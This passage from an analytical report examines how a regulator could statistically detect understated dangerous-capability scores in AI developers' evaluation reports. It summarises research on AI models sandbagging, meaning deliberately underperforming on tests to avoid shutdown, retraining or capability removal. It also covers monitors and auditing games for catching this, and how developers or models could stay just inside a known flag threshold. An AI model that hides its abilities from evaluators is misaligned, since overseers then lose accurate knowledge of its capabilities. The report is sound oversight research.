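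Correlation between scores also makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary. At a correlation of 0.5, an honest report has about a 3.5% chance of any false flag, instead of 5%. The regulator could bring that chance back to 5% by raising the limits slightly, but only if it knew the correlation.

The value of 0.5 is an assumption. It is close to the average correlation of 0.48 that Kearns found between reasoning tasks after removing the effect of model size. But 0.48 is probably too high for this purpose, because model size is a cruder predictor than a general capability index and leaves more of the shared ability in the residuals.

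### One pooled test per report

The regulator could instead run a single test on the average residual. If all the reference models have taken the same 12 tests, it can average each model's logits, fit one line to the averages and calculate one prediction interval as before. This gives one p-value per report, so no correction is needed.

The average is less noisy than a single residual, but correlation limits the improvement, just as it does for several reference models from one developer. For k residuals with variance s² and a correlation of ρ between every pair,

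variance of the mean = s² × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k

The standard deviation of the mean of 12 residuals is 29% of that of a single residual if they are independent, and 74% if their correlation is 0.5. Adding more scores at that correlation could not bring it below 71%. If a developer under-elicited every score by 1 logit, the pooled test would flag the report more than 99% of the time with independent residuals, about 74% of the time at a correlation of 0.25, and about 54% at 0.5.

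Whether pooling works better than separate tests depends on which scores are under-elicited. The table below compares three procedures for a report with four scores in each of three domains. Each procedure limits the chance of any false flag in an honest report to about 5%, and the correlation is 0.5 throughout. A detection is a flag on an under-elicited score, or on an average that includes one. The percentages are approximate.

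| Under-elicited scores | 12 separate tests, Bonferroni | One pooled test | One pooled test per domain, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12, by 1 logit | 38% | 54% | 43% |
| The four cyber scores, by 2 logits | 69% | 31% | 83% |
| One cyber score, by 2 logits | 36% | 9% | 9% |

The pooled test works best when elicitation is weak across the whole report, for example because the team was rushed or had a small computing budget. Each score may look only slightly low, but the average is low enough to flag. The test works badly if a developer understates cyber ability and tests everything else properly. Averaging in the eight other scores then reduces an average shortfall of 2 logits in the cyber domain to 0.67 logits across the report.

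Averaging within each domain works much better in that case, but somewhat worse in the first. It matches how developers use the results, since their safety frameworks set separate thresholds for cyber, biology and AI research. When only one score is low, it does no better than full pooling.

A single domain may cover skills that should be tested separately. Epoch AI distinguishes finding software flaws from exploiting them, and the roughly fifteen benchmarks in its survey mostly measure exploitation. A model that held back only when searching for flaws would therefore barely lower the average. If the regulator cared about both skills, it could pool the scores for each separately, but adding a pool would make the Bonferroni limit stricter for every pool.

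A pooled test is also more sensitive to innocent causes that affect every score, because averaging largely cancels independent errors but not a shared one. If the index value is 3 points too high, the pooled test flags about 19% of honest reports, compared with about 14% for 12 separate tests with a Bonferroni correction. Before opening an inquiry based on a pooled test, the regulator should check the index value and whether the developer counted refusals as failures.

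### Fixing the tests before the report arrives

All these calculations assume that the regulator knew which scores it would test before it saw them. Suppose it reads 12 honest, independent scores, picks the two that look lowest and applies a Bonferroni correction for two tests. Its limit for each score is then 2.5%, and it will flag at least one score 26% of the time. It should correct for 12 tests, because it looked at all 12 scores to find the lowest two.

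The regulator also has to choose between pooled and separate tests before seeing the scores. A regulator that tried all three procedures in the table and used whichever produced a flag could have a false-alarm rate of up to 15%. Tests have to be assigned to domains in advance for the same reason. Otherwise, the regulator could count a test of biological software under either biology or AI research, depending on which made the report look worse.

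Developers have the opposite incentive. If they can choose which results to publish, they can leave out the ones the regulator would flag. They can also publish more tests. If a developer added 18 well-elicited scores to the original 12, the Bonferroni flag line in the worked example would fall from 23% to about 17%, and the chance of detecting a 2-logit shortfall on one score would fall from about 36% to 22%. In a pooled test, the extra scores would dilute the shortfall.

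Developers sometimes have good reasons to change their tests. OpenAI retired two of its older cyber tests because models had come close to the maximum score, and is considering the same for two biological ones. It is also retiring a test of protein binding, partly because some versions of the model worked out from a variable name that each set of candidates contained one correct answer.

GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on that protein test, compared with 7.6% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a DNA design test that OpenAI is also retiring, the score fell from 13.7% to 11.3%. OpenAI says it began working on replacements before it tested GPT-6 Astra, and it published results on both old tests one last time. If it had dropped the tests instead, a regulator would have missed two low scores without knowing it. Requiring developers to report a test once more when they retire it would prevent this,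 and would give the regulator results for the same model on both the old test and its replacement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the evaluations used to assess each risk threshold from "additional informational assessments". A regulator could apply its flag only to the first group. It would have to agree with the developer on the two groups before testing began, since otherwise the developer could move a low score into the second group afterwards.

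The Frontier Model Forum notes that benchmarks for dangerous capabilities change rapidly. The regulator would therefore have to update its list of tests regularly, and each new test would need its own reference scores. The regulator would also need a rule for missing results, because setting a list would achieve little if a developer could leave out a listed test without consequence. It should ask for an explanation or run the missing test itself.

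## How much under-elicitation the flag misses

The regulator will catch most reports in which weak testing has lowered the score a lot, but will miss many in which it has lowered the score a little, so a miss rate is only meaningful for a shortfall of a given size. Published comparisons of weak and strong elicitation give some idea of how large these shortfalls could be.

### How far weak elicitation has lowered real scores

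Stein-Perlman's *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* criticised several developers' tests in 2025, using examples it described as cherry-picked. The examples show how large an under-elicitation gap can get, but they are weak evidence of its typical size.

The largest gap comes from CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests that Meta published in 2024. Meta's researchers concluded from the low scores that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the set-up was unrealistically hard. A model received a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would break the program, without writing out any reasoning.

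Glazunov and Brand let the models reason at length, run Python scripts, use a debugger and work in up to 16 steps. Their software checked each solution automatically. On tests of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% in Meta's paper to 71% with one attempt and 100% with ten. GPT-4 Turbo is OpenAI's model, though Stein-Perlman presents the 5% as a result for one of Meta's own. Glazunov and Brand also reran the original prompt, which separates the effect of the tools from that of extra attempts.

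| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |

The tools helped the two strongest models far more than extra attempts did. Neither prompt told the models to exploit a vulnerability, and adding one sentence that did so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 26% to as much as 72%.

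Some of the apparent gains were spurious. On a second group of tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 16% to 76%, but many of the programs had an unintended flaw that was easy to trigger. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score with the same tools and 20 attempts was 55%. So a higher score from a second tester doesn't always show that the first tester did a bad job.

The other two cases involve RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a modified subset of four tasks and reported an average of 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the solution the model starts with and 1 is an expert's. According to Stein-Perlman, the previous model scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests and 0.51 in METR's. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because their infrastructure differed, and Stein-Perlman had not investigated how METR calculated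 its figure. Anthropic also ran one of the tasks only four times. Under-elicitation may explain much of the gap, but differences in scoring and chance could explain some of it.

The last case is mainly a change in how the score was calculated. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives an average RE-Bench score of 0.73. Stein-Perlman puts Google's original figure at about 0.15, before the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. The score could rise almost fivefold without any improvement in the model or its tools.

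Both RE-Bench cases are now mostly of historical interest. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which summarises METR's later results as passes and failures, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of 97%. But the causes of the gaps persist. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026, refusals lowered its scores on several biological tests.

RE-Bench scores can exceed 1, so they can't properly be converted to logits. If they were ordinary percentages, the gap between Anthropic and METR would be about 1.4 logits and the change in Google's score about 2.7. The table also includes three results from ordinary benchmarks, which convert more cleanly. Two of them come from Google's model card, which lists competitors' scores with and without extra attempts.

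| Change in elicitation | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and room to reason (GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows, 2024) | 2% | 71% | 4.8 |
| One sentence added to the prompt (Gemini 1.5 Flash, buffer overflows, 2024) | 26% | 72% | 2.0 |
| Refusals counted as correct (GPT-6 Astra, tacit biological knowledge, 2026) | 63.3% | 90.0% | 1.65 at most |
| Majority vote over 64 answers (Grok 3, mathematics, 2025) | 77.3% | 93.3% | 1.4 |
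| Better public tools (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, programming, 2025) | 33% | 62.2% | 1.2 |
| Several answers in parallel, with the model's developer scoring them (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, science, 2025) | 78.2% | 84.8% | 0.4 |

The 4.8-logit gap comes from a test that severely limited what the models could do, and a large developer is unlikely to test a flagship model that way today. Gaps of 0.4 to 2 logits are more plausible for a developer that tests seriously but stops too early or leaves out a useful tool. How far a regulator can trust a flag depends on how often gaps of any size occur, which is a separate question.

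### The detection rate for one score

In the worked example, the regulator divides the residual by its estimate of the typical prediction error, 0.73 logits, and at a 5% stated rate flags the report if the result is below −1.81. For an adequately elicited score, the result follows Student's t distribution. Under-elicitation moves the centre of the distribution down, which gives a noncentral t distribution:

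detection rate = P(T < −t), where T has n − 2 degrees of freedom and noncentrality −(shortfall / typical prediction error)

A shortfall of 1 logit has a noncentrality of −1 / 0.73, or about −1.37. Twelve reference models give ten degrees of freedom. The next table gives the results for several shortfalls, starting from the predicted score of 77%.

| Shortfall in logits | 77% becomes | Detection at a 5% stated rate | Detection at a 1% stated rate |
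|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 16% | 4% |
| 1 | 55% | 36% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 61% | 29% |
| 2 | 31% | 82% | 52% |
| 3 | 14% | 98% | 89% |

On a 40-task test, a 1-logit shortfall would mean that the model solved 22 tasks when it could have solved 31. The regulator would miss this shortfall nearly two times in three at the 5% rate and seven times in eight at the 1% rate. For an 80% chance of a flag, the shortfall would have to be about 1.95 logits at the 5% rate, which would lower a score of 77% to 32%, and about 2.7 logits at the 1% rate, which would lower it to 18%.

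If the gaps measured on real models occurred in the worked example, the regulator would catch the effect of the missing sentence in the prompt 82% of the time at the 5% false-alarm rate. It would catch the difference between simple and good public tools (1.2 logits) about 46% of the time, and the gain from several parallel answers (0.4 logits) about 14% of the time. These rates are for a report with one score, and correcting for several scores would lower them.

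More reference models would improve detection, but only up to a point. With an unlimited number, the detection rate at the 5% rate would rise from 36% to 51% for a 1-logit shortfall and from 82% to 95% for a 2-logit shortfall. The scatter of honest scores matters about as much. With twelve reference models, the regulator would catch a 1-logit shortfall 61% of the time if the residual standard deviation were 0.4 logits instead of 0.6, but only 25% of the time if it were 0.8.

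The detection rates are also averages over models, some of which are better at hacking than others with the same general capability. The table below breaks down the 36% figure for three models with the same index value and the same 1-logit shortfall.

| Score with competent elicitation | Reported score | Detection at a 5% stated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (one residual standard deviation below the line) | 40% | 73% |
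| 77% (on the line) | 55% | 28% |
| 86% (one residual standard deviation above the line) | 69% | 4% |

The regulator is thus about 18 times as likely to catch the shortfall in the model weakest at hacking as in the strongest of the three. The last row, rather than the average, is the relevant estimate of the chance of catching a developer that understates an exceptionally dangerous model.

### When every developer under-elicits

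The calculations so far assume that the reference scores were adequately elicited. If every developer under-elicits by the same amount, the residuals don't change, and a regulator using the 5% rate would flag 5% of reports whether the common shortfall was 0.1 logits or 3. These flags would be technically correct, because every report is under-elicited, but they would fall on models that happened to be weak at hacking.

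A partly shared shortfall has a similar effect. Suppose the reference scores are all 0.5 logits too low and a new report is 1.5 logits too low. The regulator sees a difference of only 1 logit, and its chance of catching the report falls from 61% to 36%. If half of the twelve reference scores are 1 logit too low and the rest are accurate, the line falls by about 0.5 logits and the scatter increases. The chance of catching a 1-logit shortfall drops from 36% to about one in eight.

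The CyberSecEval 2 results suggest that poor elicitation may lower strong models' scores more than weak models' scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1% with the original prompt and one attempt, and 4% with tools. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 2% to 71%. Glazunov and Brand think that a model needs a certain level of capability to benefit from a more complex set of tools. A regulator who relied on the 1% and 2% scores would conclude that hacking ability hardly rises with general capability, and would expect little improvement from the next model.

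In the worked example, suppose the shortfall in the reference scores grows steadily from zero for the weakest model (index 139) to 1 logit for the strongest (index 161). The fitted slope falls from 0.15 to about 0.10 logits per index point. At 165, the prediction falls by 1.18 logits, from 77% to about 50%, so the developer who reported 50% would be on the line.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give a reason to expect shortfalls that grow in this way. They model testing as an attempt to find the highest level of danger that an AI system can reach. Every level has a test sensitivity, which is the rate at which testers detect that a system has reached it. If a system's true level is above a danger threshold, the probability that testing misses this is

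miss probability = exp(−total sensitivity between the threshold and the true level)

The total is the sensitivity multiplied by the distance above the threshold when sensitivity is constant. In one of their illustrations, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With the weaker of two sets of tests, the chance of never detecting the crossing is just under 10%, which matches a sensitivity of about 0.5 per unit, since exp(−0.5 × 5) is 8%. They then reduce the sensitivity to 0.1 for every level above 6, as if no one had funded tests of the most dangerous skills. The chance of a miss rises to about 40%. Even with the stronger set, which is four times as sensitive at the lower levels, it rises from almost nothing to about 10%.

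Bova and colleagues argue that competition could produce such a drop in sensitivity. Developers under pressure to release first would spend less on new tests while their models kept improving, so the tests would track danger well for a while and then increasingly poorly. Because competition affects all developers, they would largely share this shortfall, and comparing them would not reveal it.

This argument comes from a theoretical model, not measurements. Bova and colleagues assume a single scale of danger, no false positives and known test sensitivities, and they choose their numbers for illustration. They say these assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to infer. They also use "detection" to mean finding a danger in an AI model, whereas a regulator's flag detects a suspicious report about one. Their theoretical model helps explain how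 the reference line could become too low, but it doesn't provide a miss rate for the flag.

To find a shared shortfall, the regulator needs scores from outside the group of developers it is comparing. If an independent team retested several of the reference models and scored well above the developers on most of them, the regulator could raise the line accordingly. It could also look at unusually high residuals. When all the reference scores are 0.5 logits too low, a developer that tests properly will tend to score above the line, and the regulator may learn more from that developer's methods than from the flagged reports.

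### When the developer knows the threshold

The detection rates also assume that nobody adjusts a report in response to the flag. A developer that knows the limit can understate a model's score without being flagged, as long as the score stays above the limit. In the worked example, any score above 47% passes at a 5% stated rate, so a developer could understate the score of a model on the line by up to 1.32 logits. At a 1% stated rate, any score above 31% passes, so the developer could understate it by up to 2 logits. If the model is one residual standard deviation better at hacking than predicted, the developer could understate its score by 0.6 logits more at either rate.

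A developer could use the allowance without intending to deceive anyone, because it might reasonably decide that a score in the expected range needs no more work. A flag meant to find weak testing could then become the standard for when testing may stop. The flag would detect almost none of the shortfalls smaller than the allowance, rather than the 16% or 36% in the table. It would still limit the size of an understatement, since a developer that wanted to avoid an inquiry could not report a score below the flag's threshold.

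A model that knew about a safety threshold could also hold back to stay below it. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, model this mathematically as an agent taking a series of 50 tests, choosing one of five actions each time. Each action produces danger scores between 0 and 90, with averages from 2.4 for the safest action to 78.4 for the most dangerous. The agent's objective is to score high, but if its running total reaches the safety threshold, the testers shut it down or retrain it. Otherwise, it can act freely for a set period after the tests. Dyer and colleagues show that the agent's best strategy can be to hold back during the tests, and that the incentive to do so grows with the length of the free period.

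They then try to tell this agent apart from an incompetent one that always takes the safest action. For each sequence of scores, they calculate its probability under each agent and take the ratio. They start by assuming sandbagging and clear the agent only if the scores fit incompetence sufficiently better. A regulator using a flag starts with the opposite assumption, that the report is adequate.

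Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 sequences of each kind for every setting. With a lenient threshold of 500 points, the test separated the two agents almost perfectly, because the sandbagging agent could take some dangerous actions without reaching the threshold, and these revealed that it was sandbagging. With the strictest threshold, 100 points, the test became almost useless once the free period reached 100 steps, because an agent that can take hardly any dangerous actions has to behave like an incompetent one nearly all the time. The method that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried on real models was also weakest against consistent caution. The incompetent agent, which is honest, would often reach the strictest threshold too, since it would average 120 points over 50 tests if nobody stopped it.

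Dyer and colleagues' results depend on the strong assumptions that the agent knows the threshold and acts optimally, that honest incompetence takes one known form, and that the tester knows the probability of every score under both kinds of behaviour. Their study did not involve an actual AI model. They also acknowledge that an advanced agent might anticipate the test and hold back in a less detectable way. A regulator would also need the score on each task, in order.

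They suggest keeping the agent unaware of how strict the threshold is. But if a regulator kept the threshold secret from companies, an honest developer could not check its own results against it.

### What repeated reports add

A shortfall too small to detect in one report may become detectable across several. If a developer under-elicits every model by 1 logit, its residuals will average about −1, while the random deviations of individual models partly cancel out. Error in the line does not cancel, because the regulator uses the same line for every report.

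The table below shows the detection rate for a steady 1-logit shortfall at a 5% stated rate. For simplicity, all the developer's models have an index value of 165 and the regulator uses the same twelve reference models throughout. In the last column, half of the variance in honest residuals comes from lasting differences between developers, and the regulator widens its interval to allow for this. The percentages are approximate.

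| Reports averaged | Independent residuals | Correlation of 0.5 within a developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 53% | 42% |
| 5 | 59% | 44% |
| Unlimited | 73% | 47% |

The regulator catches considerably more of these developers with five reports than with one if the residuals are independent, but only 8 percentage points more if the residuals have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, it would still miss more than half of them even with an unlimited number of reports. If it ignored the correlation and used the narrower interval for independent residuals, it would wrongly flag about 9% of honest developers with five reports, instead of 5%.

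Averaging also cannot show whether a developer's residuals are low because it consistently under-elicits its models or because those models are consistently weak at hacking. More reports would only make the regulator more confident that the residuals are low.

A change over time is somewhat more informative. If a developer's residuals were near zero for several models and then fell by 1 logit, a permanent specialisation could not explain the fall, although a new training policy could. This comparison works only if the earlier scores were adequate.

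The regulator would learn more from one independent test than from a long series of reports. If an outside team runs the same 40-task test on the same model, the regulator can compare the two scores without having to predict one from general capability. If the scores were 77% and 55%, a gap of about 1 logit, the sampling noise in that gap would be about 0.5 logits with one run each, compared with a typical prediction error of 0.73. Ten runs each would reduce the noise to about 0.16 logits and make the gap unmistakable. However, the outside team would have to be good at elicitation, and the comparison would still miss a model that held back in both tests.

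## How common under-elicitation is and how often a flag is right

An independent re-test can show roughly whether a report understated its model's capabilities. Re-tests are expensive, so a regulator would like to know beforehand how likely a flag is to be right. That depends on the base rate of under-elicitation, which nobody has measured.

### Why the base rate is unknown

Most of the known cases became public because the gaps were striking, and few people would write up a hacking score that turned out to be about right. Stein-Perlman, who collected several of the cases, pointed out that companies keep most of their elicitation methods private, so outsiders cannot survey those methods systematically. Government testers know more but publish little. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has tested over 30 models and has so far shared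 its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates how common elicitation gaps are in academic papers from five applied fields. Its estimate cannot be applied to developers' reports, because academics may test a model with limited access and publish long afterwards, and developers have neither problem with their own models.

The base rate also depends on how large a gap must be to count as under-elicitation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 plots scores against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does on a problem, instead of giving a single number. If any gap counts, a developer under-elicits its model whenever it stops testing at a level of effort where the curve is still rising, and nearly every report would qualify. Far fewer would qualify if the gap had to be at least 1 logit, which is enough to lower a score from 77% to 55%.

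As an illustration, if the gaps in developers' reports followed an exponential distribution with an average of 0.4 logits, every report would have some gap, but only 29% would have a gap of at least 0.5 logits and 8% would have one of at least 1 logit. Two people who agreed on every score could then put the base rate at 100% and 8%, because one counted any gap and the other counted only gaps of at least 1 logit.

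### What independent re-tests have found

The clearest agreements between developers' and outside testers' results come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reproduced DeepSeek's result for its V4 Pro model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also reproduced Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics competition (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The next table compares these agreements with the two disagreements described earlier.

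| Outside test | Dangerous-capability test? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, science | No | Agreed with the developer |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, science and mathematics | No | Agreed with the developer |
| METR, earlier Claude model, AI research tasks | Yes | Outside score higher, 0.51 against 0.21 |
| Glazunov and Brand, GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | Yes | Outside score higher, 71% against 5% |

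The table cannot provide a base rate, because the two disagreements come from Stein-Perlman's cherry-picked examples. The agreements are also weak evidence. Developers want high scores on science and mathematics, so they have a strong reason to elicit those skills well, and CAISI ran the comparisons mainly to check its own set-up. Z.ai published no cyber scores for CAISI to compare with its own.

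CAISI did find a large discrepancy for DeepSeek, whose own results made V4 Pro look more capable than CAISI's did. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6. On a suite that CAISI had fixed in advance, it performed more like the older GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46% of CAISI's hacking challenges, and CAISI estimated from a subset of them that V4 Pro would solve about 32%. A regulator who trusted DeepSeek's general scores might have expected about 46% and seen a shortfall of 0.6 logits. CAISI measured the hacking score itself, so the inflated general scores would have caused the low residual.

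Outside testers can also under-elicit. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower when it left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies. If that means percentage points, a fall from 95.5% to 90.5% is 0.8 logits. CAISI adds that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, tools and computing budget. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that the institute may underestimate what models can do, since it often cannot fine-tune them and uses less computing power than it could. If AISI and a developer reported the same low score, both might have under-elicited the model.

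Sometimes a score depends on a disputed scoring rule, such as how to count attempts that involved cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure. A developer who reported 11 hours could be accurate or too low by a factor of 24, depending on whether exploiting a bug in the test counts as skill.

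The published record of outside testing is also selective. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could not veto publication, but any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A company's good public record may therefore partly reflect what outsiders could publish.

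### Carelessness, choice and the model's own behaviour

Carelessness probably accounts for some low scores, because developers make mistakes even in documents they know outsiders will check. When METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", which made the model look safer. Only 16 staff members took part, so one answer was 6% of the sample. The survey was Anthropic's main evidence on that point, though it was not a capability test.

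A developer's choices are harder to judge. The developer may allow one attempt per task because that is cheaper, because earlier reports did the same, or because it wants a low score, and the score is the same in all three cases. Published curves like OpenAI's help readers see whether the score was still rising at the highest effort, but they do not show what better tools or fine-tuning would have added.

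Researchers have seen models hold back on their own in constructed tests but have found little sign of it in ordinary ones. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Goals stated in the instructions strongly influenced such deceptive behaviour, which was less common overall than in OpenAI's earlier o3. By contrast, AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, though a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

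If those transcripts were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the true share with such reasoning would be below about 0.11% at 95% confidence. But many transcripts come from the same model, and AISI warns that its monitor may not detect every form of sandbagging. The search covered only models released up to October 2025, so newer ones may differ, although they are not necessarily good at sandbagging. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that in one of Apollo Research's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the test measured and was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples.

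*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to test for sandbagging without knowing a model's true ability. The experimenters give the model a task, then repeat it with a note that the model has answered 10 questions correctly and will have some capabilities removed if it gets more than 10 right. A lower score with the note is a sign of sandbagging. Regulators could ask developers to run this comparison, but it would miss a model that held back in both conditions.

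### Why it is hard to confirm that a low score is false

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether experts could recognise deliberate underperformance when they had far better access than a regulator reading a report. A red team prepared five models and trained two to perform badly unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The trigger let the red team prove that these models still had the ability. The other three were not trained to underperform, but the red team gave two of them odd behaviours to confuse the experts.

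A "blue team" of three or four people then had to identify the sandbagging models. The team had access to the models' weights and to a weaker model that it knew was honest. It spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. In a second phase, it had up to 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. The table gives the team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

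| Model | What the red team had done | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it imitate a weaker model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made it underperform on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Nothing that lowered its scores; it overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Nothing that lowered its scores; it switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Padded a weak model to look larger | 95% | 95% |

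In the first phase, the blue team strongly suspected four models, but only one was sandbagging. That is a 25% success rate, whereas choosing a model at random would have been right 40% of the time. The team also declared Cedar the only model fit to deploy. After the second phase, it strongly suspected three models and was again right about one. The team probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for every sandbagging model and at most 50% for every honest one. In an earlier trial with simpler models that had no misleading habits, it caught one of two sandbagging models and suspected no honest ones.

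Yew is the false alarm most like one a regulator might raise. It was a copy of the weak comparison model with extra layers that did nothing, and the blue team was suspicious partly because it expected a larger model to do better. A regulator who overestimates a model's general capability makes the same mistake. Cedar is an example of a miss, because it underperformed on general tests as well as hacking ones, so a hacking score predicted from its general scores would have been lower too.

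Fine-tuning was effective at bringing out hidden ability. Training on a single worked example restored Cedar's performance. Later analysis found that the same method would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team ran out of time to try it. Fine-tuning also improved honest models, however. Baobab gained 10 points (0.4 logits) on GPQA-Diamond, from a starting score of about 50%. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain was unrelated to the sandbagging the red team had trained into it.

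This matters less to a regulator who cares only whether a score was too low. Baobab was honest, but if one example raised its score by 0.4 logits, its original score was under-elicited by the definition used here. Proving that somebody had held the score down would be much harder. The organisers could not reliably verify that a model had lost a skill, so they barred the red team from lowering an honest model's score by more than five points. Some gains were also artificial. In noughts and crosses, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

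The organisers say they cannot estimate detection rates from ten models and one blue team across both games. The two sandbagging models in the main game came from the same base model, and the red team trained them directly to underperform. This direct training may make them harder to spot than a model that developed the behaviour without it, but it may also make the hidden ability easier to restore. In a later experiment covered by The Decoder, training recovered 88% of true capability on mathematics and 99% on science, but these shares fell to 36% and 60% when the supervisor was very weak. So an outside team could fine-tune a model, see a modest gain and still leave much of its ability hidden.

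### Two readings of the same evidence

Critics who think under-elicitation is routine argue that a low score is cheaper and more convenient, and they note that outsiders who improved the tools have sometimes found much higher scores. *Frontier Lag* reports METR's finding that differences in elicitation matter much more on some tasks than differences between versions of a model. In AISI's data, the best outside tools raised success on SWE-bench by almost 40% in late 2024. That advantage has since narrowed, perhaps because basic tools have improved, or perhaps only because the benchmark has become too easy to show a difference.

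The opposing view, that developers' current assessments are broadly reliable, rests on outsiders' conclusions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. AISI found no spontaneous sandbagging. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in comparison models. Claude Opus 4.6 also came close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those scores could be only slightly too low.

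METR's review gives some support to both views. METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field. The reassuring evidence is mostly about safety conclusions, while the base rate is about scores. A developer can publish a score that is 1 logit too low and still be right that the model is safe, as long as the model is far from the danger threshold.

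Neither side has estimated how common under-elicitation is. For a cut-off of 1 logit, 2% is a reasonable stand-in for the optimistic view, 10% for a middle view, and 30% for the pessimistic view. The public evidence does not rule out any of the three.

### What random re-tests could establish

A regulator could narrow this range by choosing reports at random and having an independent team repeat their tests. If the base rate is b, the chance that n randomly chosen reports include no under-elicited ones is (1 − b)^n. The highest base rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

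upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten re-tests, the limit is 26%, so ten clean results would exclude the pessimistic figure of 30% at that confidence level but would not distinguish 2% from 10%.

| Random re-tests | Upper limit if none is under-elicited | Upper limit if one is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 149 | 2% | 3% |

At twelve reports a year, 59 re-tests would take about five years even if the regulator re-tested every report, and developers' methods would change in the meantime. A regulator interested only in the current year could re-test ten of that year's twelve reports and, if it found nothing wrong, be 95% confident that at most one of the twelve was under-elicited.

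These limits assume that every re-test gives the right answer. With one run each of a 40-task test, the difference between two scores has sampling noise of about 0.5 logits, so the re-test would show a gap of at least 1 logit in only half of the reports whose true gap was exactly 1. Ten re-tests that found no such gap would then be consistent with a base rate as high as 52%. Noise would also make a report with no true gap appear at least 1 logit too low about 2% of the time, which gives a 21% chance of at least one false finding in ten re-tests. Running each test ten times would remove most errors of both kinds.

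The regulator must choose reports to re-test at random, because re-testing only flagged reports would eventually show how often its flags were right, but not how many under-elicited reports had passed. It would also learn slowly, since with a base rate of 10% and a stated rate of 5%, twelve single-score reports a year would produce about one flag. If four of the first ten flags proved correct, the true share could still be anywhere from 15% to 70%.

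### The share of flags that are right

Bayes' theorem combines the base rate with the two error rates:

share of flags that are right = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

In the worked example, a regulator using a stated false-alarm rate of 5% catches 36% of 1-logit shortfalls. If 10% of 1,000 reports are under-elicited, the regulator flags 36 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 adequately elicited ones. So 36 of its 81 flags, or 44%, are right.

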